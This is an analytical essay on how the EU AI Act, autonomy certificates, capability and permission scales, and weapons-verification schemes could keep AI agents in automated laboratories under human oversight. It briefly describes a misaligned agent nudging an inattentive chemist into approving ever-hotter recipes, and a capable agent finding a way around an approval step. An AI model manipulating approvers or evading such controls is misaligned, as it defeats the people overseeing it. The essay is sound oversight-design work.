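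A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, which also include the training data and the number of users, so no single criterion is decisive. A model with a dozen tools but few users might never qualify.

EU legislators evidently considered autonomy and tools relevant to the danger of a general model, yet left them out of the exemption for narrow tasks. A reasonable explanation is that many of the uses in Annex III involve decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a visa, and the main danger is that a system influences the decision unfairly. Systemic risk concerns harm on a larger scale, where what a model can do by itself matters more. But this doesn't justify ignoring tools when a narrow system operates physical equipment.

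Drafters would also need to reword the criterion before using it in an exemption. A model's tools depend on who is using it, and GPT-5's tools changed partway through the Ginkgo project. A rule about "the tools it has access to" should therefore apply to each deployed system.

### How the Act handles change

Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission explains that this includes the context and conditions of use described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider advertises its system for almost any use, the Commission will assume that the intended purpose includes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising encourages them.

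The conditions of use could in principle limit autonomy. If the instructions require a clerk to check every folder, an office that skips this check is no longer using the system as intended. But the provider writes the instructions and can omit this requirement.

Article 43(4) also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3(23), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance, much as the FDA allows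 for medical devices.

This works poorly for exempt systems because they have no original conformity assessment to compare a change with. The duty in Article 72 to monitor a system after release also applies only to high-risk systems. (The Omnibus dropped plans for a binding monitoring template and asked the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by September 2027.) An exempt system has an entry in the database and a document written before its release, and both may be years out of date.

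An exempt system can become high-risk if its purpose changes. A provider that changes the purpose has to classify the system again. If someone else changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes them the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

The Omnibus set out the original provider's duties to the new one in more detail. The original provider must supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing, and it can be fined if it doesn't. None of these duties apply if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious provider will include that statement in every contract, and the new provider will then have to find the system's weaknesses for itself.

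A high-risk system that is on the market before its start date is also exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An engineer could arguably give an old system permission to send emails without changing its design, even though this changes what the system can do.

### A visa-file sorter that starts to act

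Suppose a company sells a visa office a program that organises applications. The table tracks the program as the office gives it more to do.

| What the program does | Classification under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts scanned documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Exempt | It does not rank, hide or judge documents |
| Returns incomplete forms to applicants | Probably exempt | The Commission accepts that flagging forms for return could be a procedural task |
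| Runs all night, with nobody checking the folders | Probably exempt | The task is the same |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | It makes a value judgement that could influence the examiner |
| Refuses an application if a form is not returned within 30 days | High-risk | It decides the outcome |

The third and fifth classifications are inferences from the draft's reasoning, and the others are based on its examples. The program gains a tool in the second row, when it starts contacting applicants, and autonomy in the third, but remains exempt after both changes. It loses the exemption when it begins to influence the decision, as in the last two rows.

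This seems mostly right for visas, because the harm to prevent is an unfair refusal. But removing the clerk in the third row can make the last step more dangerous. Suppose the office handles 100,000 applications a year and the program misfiles a document in 1% of them. An examiner who can't find a bank statement will look in the other folders, so each of the 1,000 errors takes a few minutes to fix. If the program files just as accurately but automatically refuses applications with missing documents as incomplete, up to 1,000 people could be denied visas because of a filing error.

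Responsibility depends on who makes the change. If the company adds automatic refusals in an update, it changes the program's purpose and must meet the high-risk requirements. The office's staff could instead leave the program unchanged and write a short script that reads the folders and sends the refusal letters. The office would then probably become the provider under Article 25, because it had given the program a new purpose. The Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on that article, which may settle cases like this. If they confirm this reading, the Act would also offer an answer to the problem of the clinic that, without involving the manufacturer, sets its records system to order referrals.

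Once the office was the provider, it would need a conformity assessment, human oversight and a monitoring plan. It could include planned monthly retraining in the original assessment. Later extending the program from tourist visas to asylum claims would probably count as a new purpose and require another assessment.

All this depends on the office recognising that a short script has made it a provider. If it doesn't, the database would still describe a program that files documents, and the first outsider to learn that the program does more than that might be an applicant who receives a refusal letter.

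### Does the Act fit agents?

In its draft, the Commission applies the Act's existing concepts to agents. It classifies them by intended purpose and assesses their connected parts together. This avoids the need to define "agent", a word for which Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that describes which systems an independent assessor is competent to examine. The Commission also reviews the high-risk uses every year and can add new ones, so it can respond to some new kinds of agent without new legislation.

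One objection to the Commission's approach is that a provider states a system's purpose before selling it, but an agent chooses many of its actions afterwards. For example, a manager might ask an AI office assistant with access to email, spreadsheets and the web to shortlist job applicants, which is a listed high-risk use. Under the draft, the assistant may have been high-risk from the start unless its provider had consistently excluded such uses. The provider must therefore either meet the high-risk requirements for a product that mostly arranges meetings, or publish exclusions that customers may ignore. The Commission can fairly reply that the provider could also build the assistant to refuse such requests.

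The Act is harder to apply to tools. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies its tools or components, except for certain free and open-source ones. This works when a company buys a document reader and builds it into a product, but works badly when an agent finds an online service by itself and uses it once. The provider could restrict the agent to approved services, which would be safer but would give customers less reason to buy an agent.

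The rule on substantial modification has a similar weakness. If the original assessment covers an agent that may use any tool it finds, every new tool is arguably a planned change that requires no new assessment. If the assessment lists ten tools, an eleventh may well require one. An assessor should insist on a list of tools, but the definition doesn't clearly require it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, discusses substantial modification and the division of responsibility among companies that build on one another's AI.

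The listed areas are a more basic limitation. An agent that breaks into another company's computers while carrying out a harmless task falls outside them, because it is not making a decision about anyone's job, visa or benefits. The rules on general-purpose models may apply to the model behind it, but a small model might not meet the criteria for systemic risk. The Act seems well suited to an agent sold for a listed use, but much less suited to a general assistant whose customers decide what it does. It leaves most of the risks of an unattended laboratory to other laws.

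The Commission may still revise its position. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

The Omnibus also contains a test that goes beyond intended purpose. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and, unless the provider has adequate safeguards, systems that can foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". This wording resembles "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, but under the Omnibus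 a provider can comply by making the misuse difficult.

A similar test could work for the narrow-task exemption. The visa program would lose its exemption if an office could make it refuse applications by changing a setting and the company had done nothing to prevent this. Adding such a test would probably require new legislation. Article 6 lets the Commission add or modify conditions when there is evidence that more systems are harmless, and requires it to delete a condition when that is necessary to maintain protection, but neither power fits a new limit on autonomy or tools well.

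## Autonomy certificates and a worked recertification

Under the AI Act, a company can give an exempt system new tools without anyone checking the exemption again. An autonomy certificate would lapse when the company added those tools. Feng and colleagues propose it as a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit METR or a private company, would issue it. Developers would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

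The proposal covers agents in general. To see how it might work as a condition of an exemption, suppose the materials company from the comparison of the two draft bans holds an exemption for its crystal model. At first the model only gives advice, and a chemist makes the compounds she finds promising. The company later connects the model to a robot and a furnace, and then lets a general agent call the model.

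### The autonomy case

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, along with an "autonomy case", which Feng and colleagues modelled on the safety case. In both, the developer sets objectives, argues that the agent meets them, supplies evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. In an autonomy case, though, the developer argues that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher, rather than that it is safe. The issuer then runs its own tests in private. If the agent fails them, the developer has to revise the agent, the case or both.

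Once the materials company had a robot, it might claim level 4, at which the user approves consequential actions. The main objective of its case would be to show that no recipe reaches the furnace without the chemist's approval. As evidence, it could submit the software that passes jobs to the robot, and logs of what happened when she refused a recipe or didn't answer. The case would hold only for one building, one furnace and a list of powders.

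Feng and colleagues accept reading an agent's code as an easy first check, but they don't think code reveals enough about how it deals with its user. An agent told to seek approval for consequential actions has to judge which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues consider that an open problem. The materials model might treat an extra 200 °C as a minor adjustment. The company can avoid relying on the model's judgement by requiring approval for every recipe.

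### Finding the least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help. The evaluators choose a set of tasks and a pass mark. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches the mark they rate it level 5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at level 4. The user becomes more involved in each later round until the agent passes, and the evaluators work out the level from a record of the help it received. Rating an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so evaluators can save time by starting at the level they expect.

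The result depends mainly on the agent's ability, whereas an exemption has to limit what the agent may do. Suppose the materials company's agent makes 80% of its target compounds alone and 92% when the chemist vets its recipes. It would be rated level 5 if the pass mark were 75% and level 4 if it were 90%. The laboratory is the same in both cases, so a company that wanted a lower rating could get one by asking for a harder test. An incompetent agent might be rated lower still, even though its owner could run it unattended and it would probably do more harm than a competent one.

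The evaluation detects limits the developer built into the equipment. If the robot's software rejects every unapproved recipe, the agent makes nothing in the first round and can't reach level 5, however good its chemistry. But the score alone doesn't show whether a failing agent was blocked or incompetent. The helper in a test may also be more alert than a user at work. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

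An issuer could add a simpler test of the limit itself. In this test, the chemist refuses a recipe or goes home without answering. The evaluators then tell the agent to send the job straight to the robot, and a technician with ordinary access tries to switch off the approval step. The laboratory passes if the furnace stays cold every time. The result doesn't depend on where the issuer sets a pass mark, but a more capable agent might find a way around the limit that the evaluators hadn't tried.

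### Rating permission separately

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil and developed the scales to review its agents. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval first.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what people still do |
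|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out the work, calling the agent for single tasks |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with a decision | Take every action, with the agent only advising |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that people define | Supervise, and approve actions unless they can reverse them or limit the harm |
| 4 | Break an open-ended goal into steps and complete it | Set goals and limits beforehand, without approving single actions |
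| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Set policy |

A reviewer first rates the system's capability, and that rating sets the highest permission level the system can receive. The reviewer then checks whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if not, moves down one level at a time until it is. If even level 1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system.

An ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at 4, because it can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a diagnosis and a repair. They limit its permission to 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Its individual agents rate only 3 for capability, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would underrate the whole system.

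The company's other example helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its capability is 3, but ExxonMobil only lets it advise, because interpreting the reports takes engineering judgement and a company can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

Both examples come from the company that wrote the scales. Zheng and colleagues describe the decisions but provide no figures on incidents, and they leave the question of how much reviewers' ratings vary for later. ExxonMobil also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, whereas a regulator would have to decide that for an exempted system. The company can raise a system's permission from 2 to 3 without rating its capability again. That saves work inside a company, but under an exemption such a change should prompt a new test.

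A certificate would also have to name its scale, because the same level can mean different things on different scales. At level 4 on the scale from Feng and colleagues, a person approves consequential actions, but at level 4 on ExxonMobil's, a person doesn't approve individual actions.

The crystal model alone would probably rate 1 for capability on ExxonMobil's scale, since it returns a prediction when called. With a robot and planning software, the system would rate at least 3. Zheng and colleagues point out that people can undo a coding agent's changes to stored code but not control commands in a chemical process. Heating powders is more like the chemical process. The company could therefore justify permission level 3 while the chemist approved each recipe. Removing her approval would raise the permission level to 4 and require a much stronger case.

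An exemption's certificate could state both ratings. The assisted evaluation would provide evidence for the first, and attempts to bypass the approval step would provide evidence for the second.

### The baseline record

An issuer can't recognise a change without a record of the starting point. Since September 2026, the US Department of Defense has required teams that develop software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A laboratory's record would have to cover its equipment and staff too. The department also requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

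The company could identify the model by recording a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so an inspector can check which model is running without taking a copy. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes hashing approved code so that inspectors can detect later changes.

| Item | While the model only advises | After the company adds the robot |
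|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Hash of the model file | Hashes of the model file and the planning software |
| **Tools** | None | One robot, one X-ray instrument, and one furnace with a thermal fuse |
| **Network** | The company's internal network | A separate network on which only the checking program can send jobs to the robot |
| **Human checks** | The chemist chooses the compounds and makes them | The chemist approves each recipe before heating |
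| **Volume** | About 5 samples a week | At most 24 recipes a day |
| **Permitted callers** | Three named chemists | The same chemists and the planning software |

The volume belongs in the record because it determines how much attention the chemist can give each recipe.

### A response for each change

Feng and colleagues propose that the developer repeat the whole procedure when an agent's specifications or environment change, with a faster route for minor updates. The drafters of an exemption would need to define beforehand which changes are minor.

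In the table below, "log" means the company records the change for later inspection. "Notify" means it tells the regulator and carries on. "Re-test" means it waits for the issuer to test the system, and "suspend" means it immediately puts the equipment in a safe state.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a new recipe with listed powders | Log | The laboratory exists to find new recipes |
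| The company retrains the model overnight, and it passes a fixed set of tests | Log | The issuer approved the tests in advance |
| The company replaces the furnace with an identical one | Notify | The limits are the same, but the new fuse could be faulty |
| A general agent gains access to the model's predictions only | Notify | The model has a new caller but no new way to affect the laboratory |
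| The company connects the robot | Re-test | The model's advice becomes action |
| The company adds a class of powders | Re-test | The powders may be hazardous |
| The chemist approves a day's recipes together | Re-test | Each recipe may get less attention |
| The laboratory needs to exceed 24 recipes a day | Re-test | The chemist may not have time to read them |
| A general agent gains the ability to submit recipes | Re-test as a new system | A different planner now controls the equipment |
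| A recipe runs without approval | Suspend | The limit has failed |
| The running model's hash matches no logged version | Suspend | Nobody knows which model is running |

Before the company could use the robot, the issuer would run the assisted evaluation on the whole laboratory, try to get a recipe past the chemist, and check that the fuse cuts the power. The nightly retraining needs much less attention because the company planned it in advance, as a medical manufacturer can with a change control plan.

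The two responses to the general agent follow the rule suggested earlier for the enzyme model. As long as the agent can only read the crystal model's predictions, the model's certificate can remain valid, though the agent's operator would need a separate certificate to connect the agent to equipment elsewhere. Once the agent can submit recipes to the company's robot, the issuer should test the agent, the model and the robot together.

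Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, so the certificate would also have to require approval by a named person. Otherwise, the general agent could approve every recipe. They also want other agents to be able to read certificates, so a well-behaved agent might notice this requirement and wait for the chemist. The software in front of the robot should enforce the requirement in any case.

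### How many hours approval takes

The published counts from A-Lab and Ginkgo make it possible to estimate the work involved. The times in the table are assumptions: 5 minutes to read one recipe or mixture, 30 minutes for a day's recipes together, and 15 minutes for a plate.

| What the chemist approves | Approvals | Minutes each | Total hours | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab: each recipe | 353 in 17 days | 5 | 29 | 12 |
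| A-Lab: each day's recipes together | 17 in 17 days | 30 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Ginkgo: each mixture | 28,008 in six months | 5 | 2,334 | 90 |
| Ginkgo: each plate | 480 in six months | 15 | 120 | 4.6 |

Ginkgo's higher published counts would raise its figures to about 115 hours a week for mixtures and 5.6 for plates.

Approving every recipe at A-Lab's pace would take less than a third of one person's working week, which a company with a robot laboratory can probably spare. Approving every mixture at Ginkgo would take more than two full-time staff. Approving by plate would take little staff time, but an average plate held about 58 mixtures, so the reviewer would have about 15 seconds for each. Approving A-Lab's recipes in daily batches would allow nearly a minute and a half per recipe.

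The delay could be a bigger burden than the labour. A chemist who works 40 hours a week is present for 24% of the time the robots could run. A recipe that the model proposes at six on Friday evening would wait 63 hours for her approval, until nine on Monday morning, even though A-Lab would heat the reaction for only four hours. She could approve a weekend's recipes on Friday, but the model couldn't then use Saturday's results to choose Sunday's experiments.

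The company could instead ask her to approve a range of powders and temperatures, and let the model choose within that range until Monday. This may well be safe for oxides that are stable in air. But she would no longer be approving individual actions, so the certificate should record permission level 4 on ExxonMobil's scale, and the issuer should test the program that enforces the range.

### When approval becomes a formality

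A five-minute review doesn't prove that the chemist read the recipe, so auditors would still need to plant bad recipes, as with a tool exemption. The certificate could at least ensure that she has time to read. If she has two hours a day for reviewing and needs five minutes per recipe, she can read 24 a day, which is the limit in the baseline record. A company that wanted to make 48 a day would need to add another reviewer or justify shorter reviews.

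Feng and colleagues raise the worse possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. If each recipe is 20 °C hotter than the one before, no single change looks alarming, but ten such increases add up to 200 °C. The approval screen should therefore compare each recipe with the certified baseline as well as with the previous recipe. This helps only with gradual changes in properties the company measures.

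For a system that generates thousands of options, human approval may be a formality whatever the company does. In that case, the issuer should certify the system as running without approval and base its decision on the list of materials, the automatic checks and the fuse. A company with an accurate level 4 permission on ExxonMobil's scale is easier to regulate than one that claims level 3 because a chemist approves options with little review.

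### When tools change every week

Suppose the company adds a tool every week and each re-test takes three working days. Re-testing after every addition would take 156 days a year, well over half the working year, and the company would probably stop reporting changes. But many new tools only read data. If only tools that could affect the equipment, the network or the approval step needed a re-test, and one in five could, the company would run about ten re-tests a year, taking about 30 days in total.

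The conditions can also specify what people must do, so that the conditions still apply when the tools change. Human Rights Watch recommends that a treaty on autonomous weapons focus on human control over the use of force, partly because drafters can't foresee every technology. Similarly, a rule that a named chemist must approve every recipe before heating would also apply to next year's robot. The issuer would still need the tool list to check whether a new tool could bypass the rule.

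US military services won't repeat a counter-drone weapon's safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and an applicant who gets no decision within 30 days notifies the office of the Secretary of War. A deadline for the issuer would also be fair to a materials company. The urgency applies less to a laboratory, which usually loses a few days of experiments by waiting, while a base under drone attack can lose lives.

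### Expiry, incidents and withdrawal

A certificate should also expire, because some deterioration doesn't trigger a review. A less experienced chemist may replace the current one, the fuse may age, and fifty small logged changes may add up to a large one. One year would be a reasonable first term. At A-Lab's pace, the laboratory would make about 7,600 recipes in that time. If none caused a dangerous accident, then by the statistical rule applied earlier to Ginkgo's plates, we could be 95% confident that the accident rate was below about one in 2,500 recipes. This assumes that the laboratory changed little during the year, which is another reason to limit changes.

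The company would report within a day any recipe that ran without approval, any temperature above the limit, and any model whose hash was not in the log. Each month it would report the chemist's refusals and the model's requests for unlisted powders.

Withdrawing a certificate must have a practical effect. Feng and colleagues compare their certificates to the ones websites use for encryption, and browsers warn users when those have expired. The robot's control software could check with the issuer each morning and refuse new jobs if the certificate was no longer valid. The software should let a reaction finish, or cool it safely, before shutting down the furnace.

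The regulator could also withdraw only part of the permission. Zheng and colleagues describe moving a system from supervised action back to advice if conditions change. The materials company would lose its robot for a while but keep the model's predictions, and the chemist could make the compounds by hand.

### When the weights are public

None of this would recall a model whose weights the company had published. People could keep copies, and the issuer couldn't know who had them or what equipment the copies were connected to. The certificate for the company's own laboratory would still work, because the regulator can lock a robot it knows about. A cloud laboratory could refuse jobs from customers without certificates. But someone who used a downloaded model with a private furnace might never apply for a certificate.

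A permission is useful only while somebody controls how the system runs, so before a company publishes a model's weights, the regulator should rate the model at the highest level of autonomy that a competent stranger could give it. The assisted evaluation suits this purpose because what the model can do with little help matters more than what its developer intended. A model that only predicts crystal stability would probably pass, but one that could plan the synthesis of a nerve agent should not, even if it had never controlled a robot.

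### When autonomy is a software setting

An inspector who visits the materials company sees the same robot and furnace whether or not the chemist approves each recipe. Arms-control experts have the same problem with armed drones. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, points out that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. In *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself. Armed forces would find software inspections far too intrusive, and could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

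Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Their scheme, which Altmann later developed, has four steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The state keeps this record.
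2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of the record with the time of the command to attack.
3. The station sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command must come first.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes periodically. Months later, they can ask for the original record of an attack, compute its hash again, and see whether it matches.

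The inspectors learn nothing about the battle from the hashes, so a state can take part without revealing its tactics. They would choose attacks to examine at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that would have needed an implausible number of operators. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons.

A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the glass box stored the hash. It doesn't prove that the operator thought about the target, or that the state didn't fake the record as it was made. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and Altmann says that ways of cheating need systematic study. Weapons that a state never registered would have no glass box. The scheme would still make large-scale cheating harder, because the state would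 need a convincing false record for every attack.

Gubrud and Altmann would also require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire. By the same standard, the chemist in the laboratory would need to see the ingredients and hazards for herself, and refuse any recipe she could judge only from the model's explanation. Gubrud and Altmann would permit autonomous defence against incoming missiles when people can't react in time, but only under human supervision and never against human targets, so the exemption limits the system's purpose, targets and autonomy.

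### US rules and the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains a rule much like the table of changes. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. The department must also watch for changes in design or environment that call for more testing.

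The directive sensibly counts a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode as autonomous, so a service generally can't avoid the review by promising to leave the autonomous mode off. An issuer could similarly certify the materials laboratory at the level its most permissive setting allows. But the department is checking its own weapons and can read their software, which a foreign inspector can't. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review.

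This policy may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, as Bloomberg reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The basic term is also in dispute, as Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

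International talks have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it will be binding, and a group of government experts will recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and that a proposal by seven of them to start negotiating rules on human control failed.

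An eventual agreement might not include inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. An agreement without inspections could still be useful. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. States would probably find it harder to give up autonomous weapons than these weapons, because a machine's faster reactions could decide a battle.

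A laboratory regulator is in a much better position than a weapons inspector. The materials company has no enemy to hide its recipes from, its furnace stays in one building, and it needs a certificate to operate. The company could send the regulator a hash of each recipe and approval before the furnace starts, which would make the log hard to rewrite later. The regulator could then compare the approvals with evidence that the model doesn't control, such as readings from a sealed electricity meter on the furnace. If the meter records 25 heatings in a day and the regulator holds only 21 approvals, four heatings need explaining.
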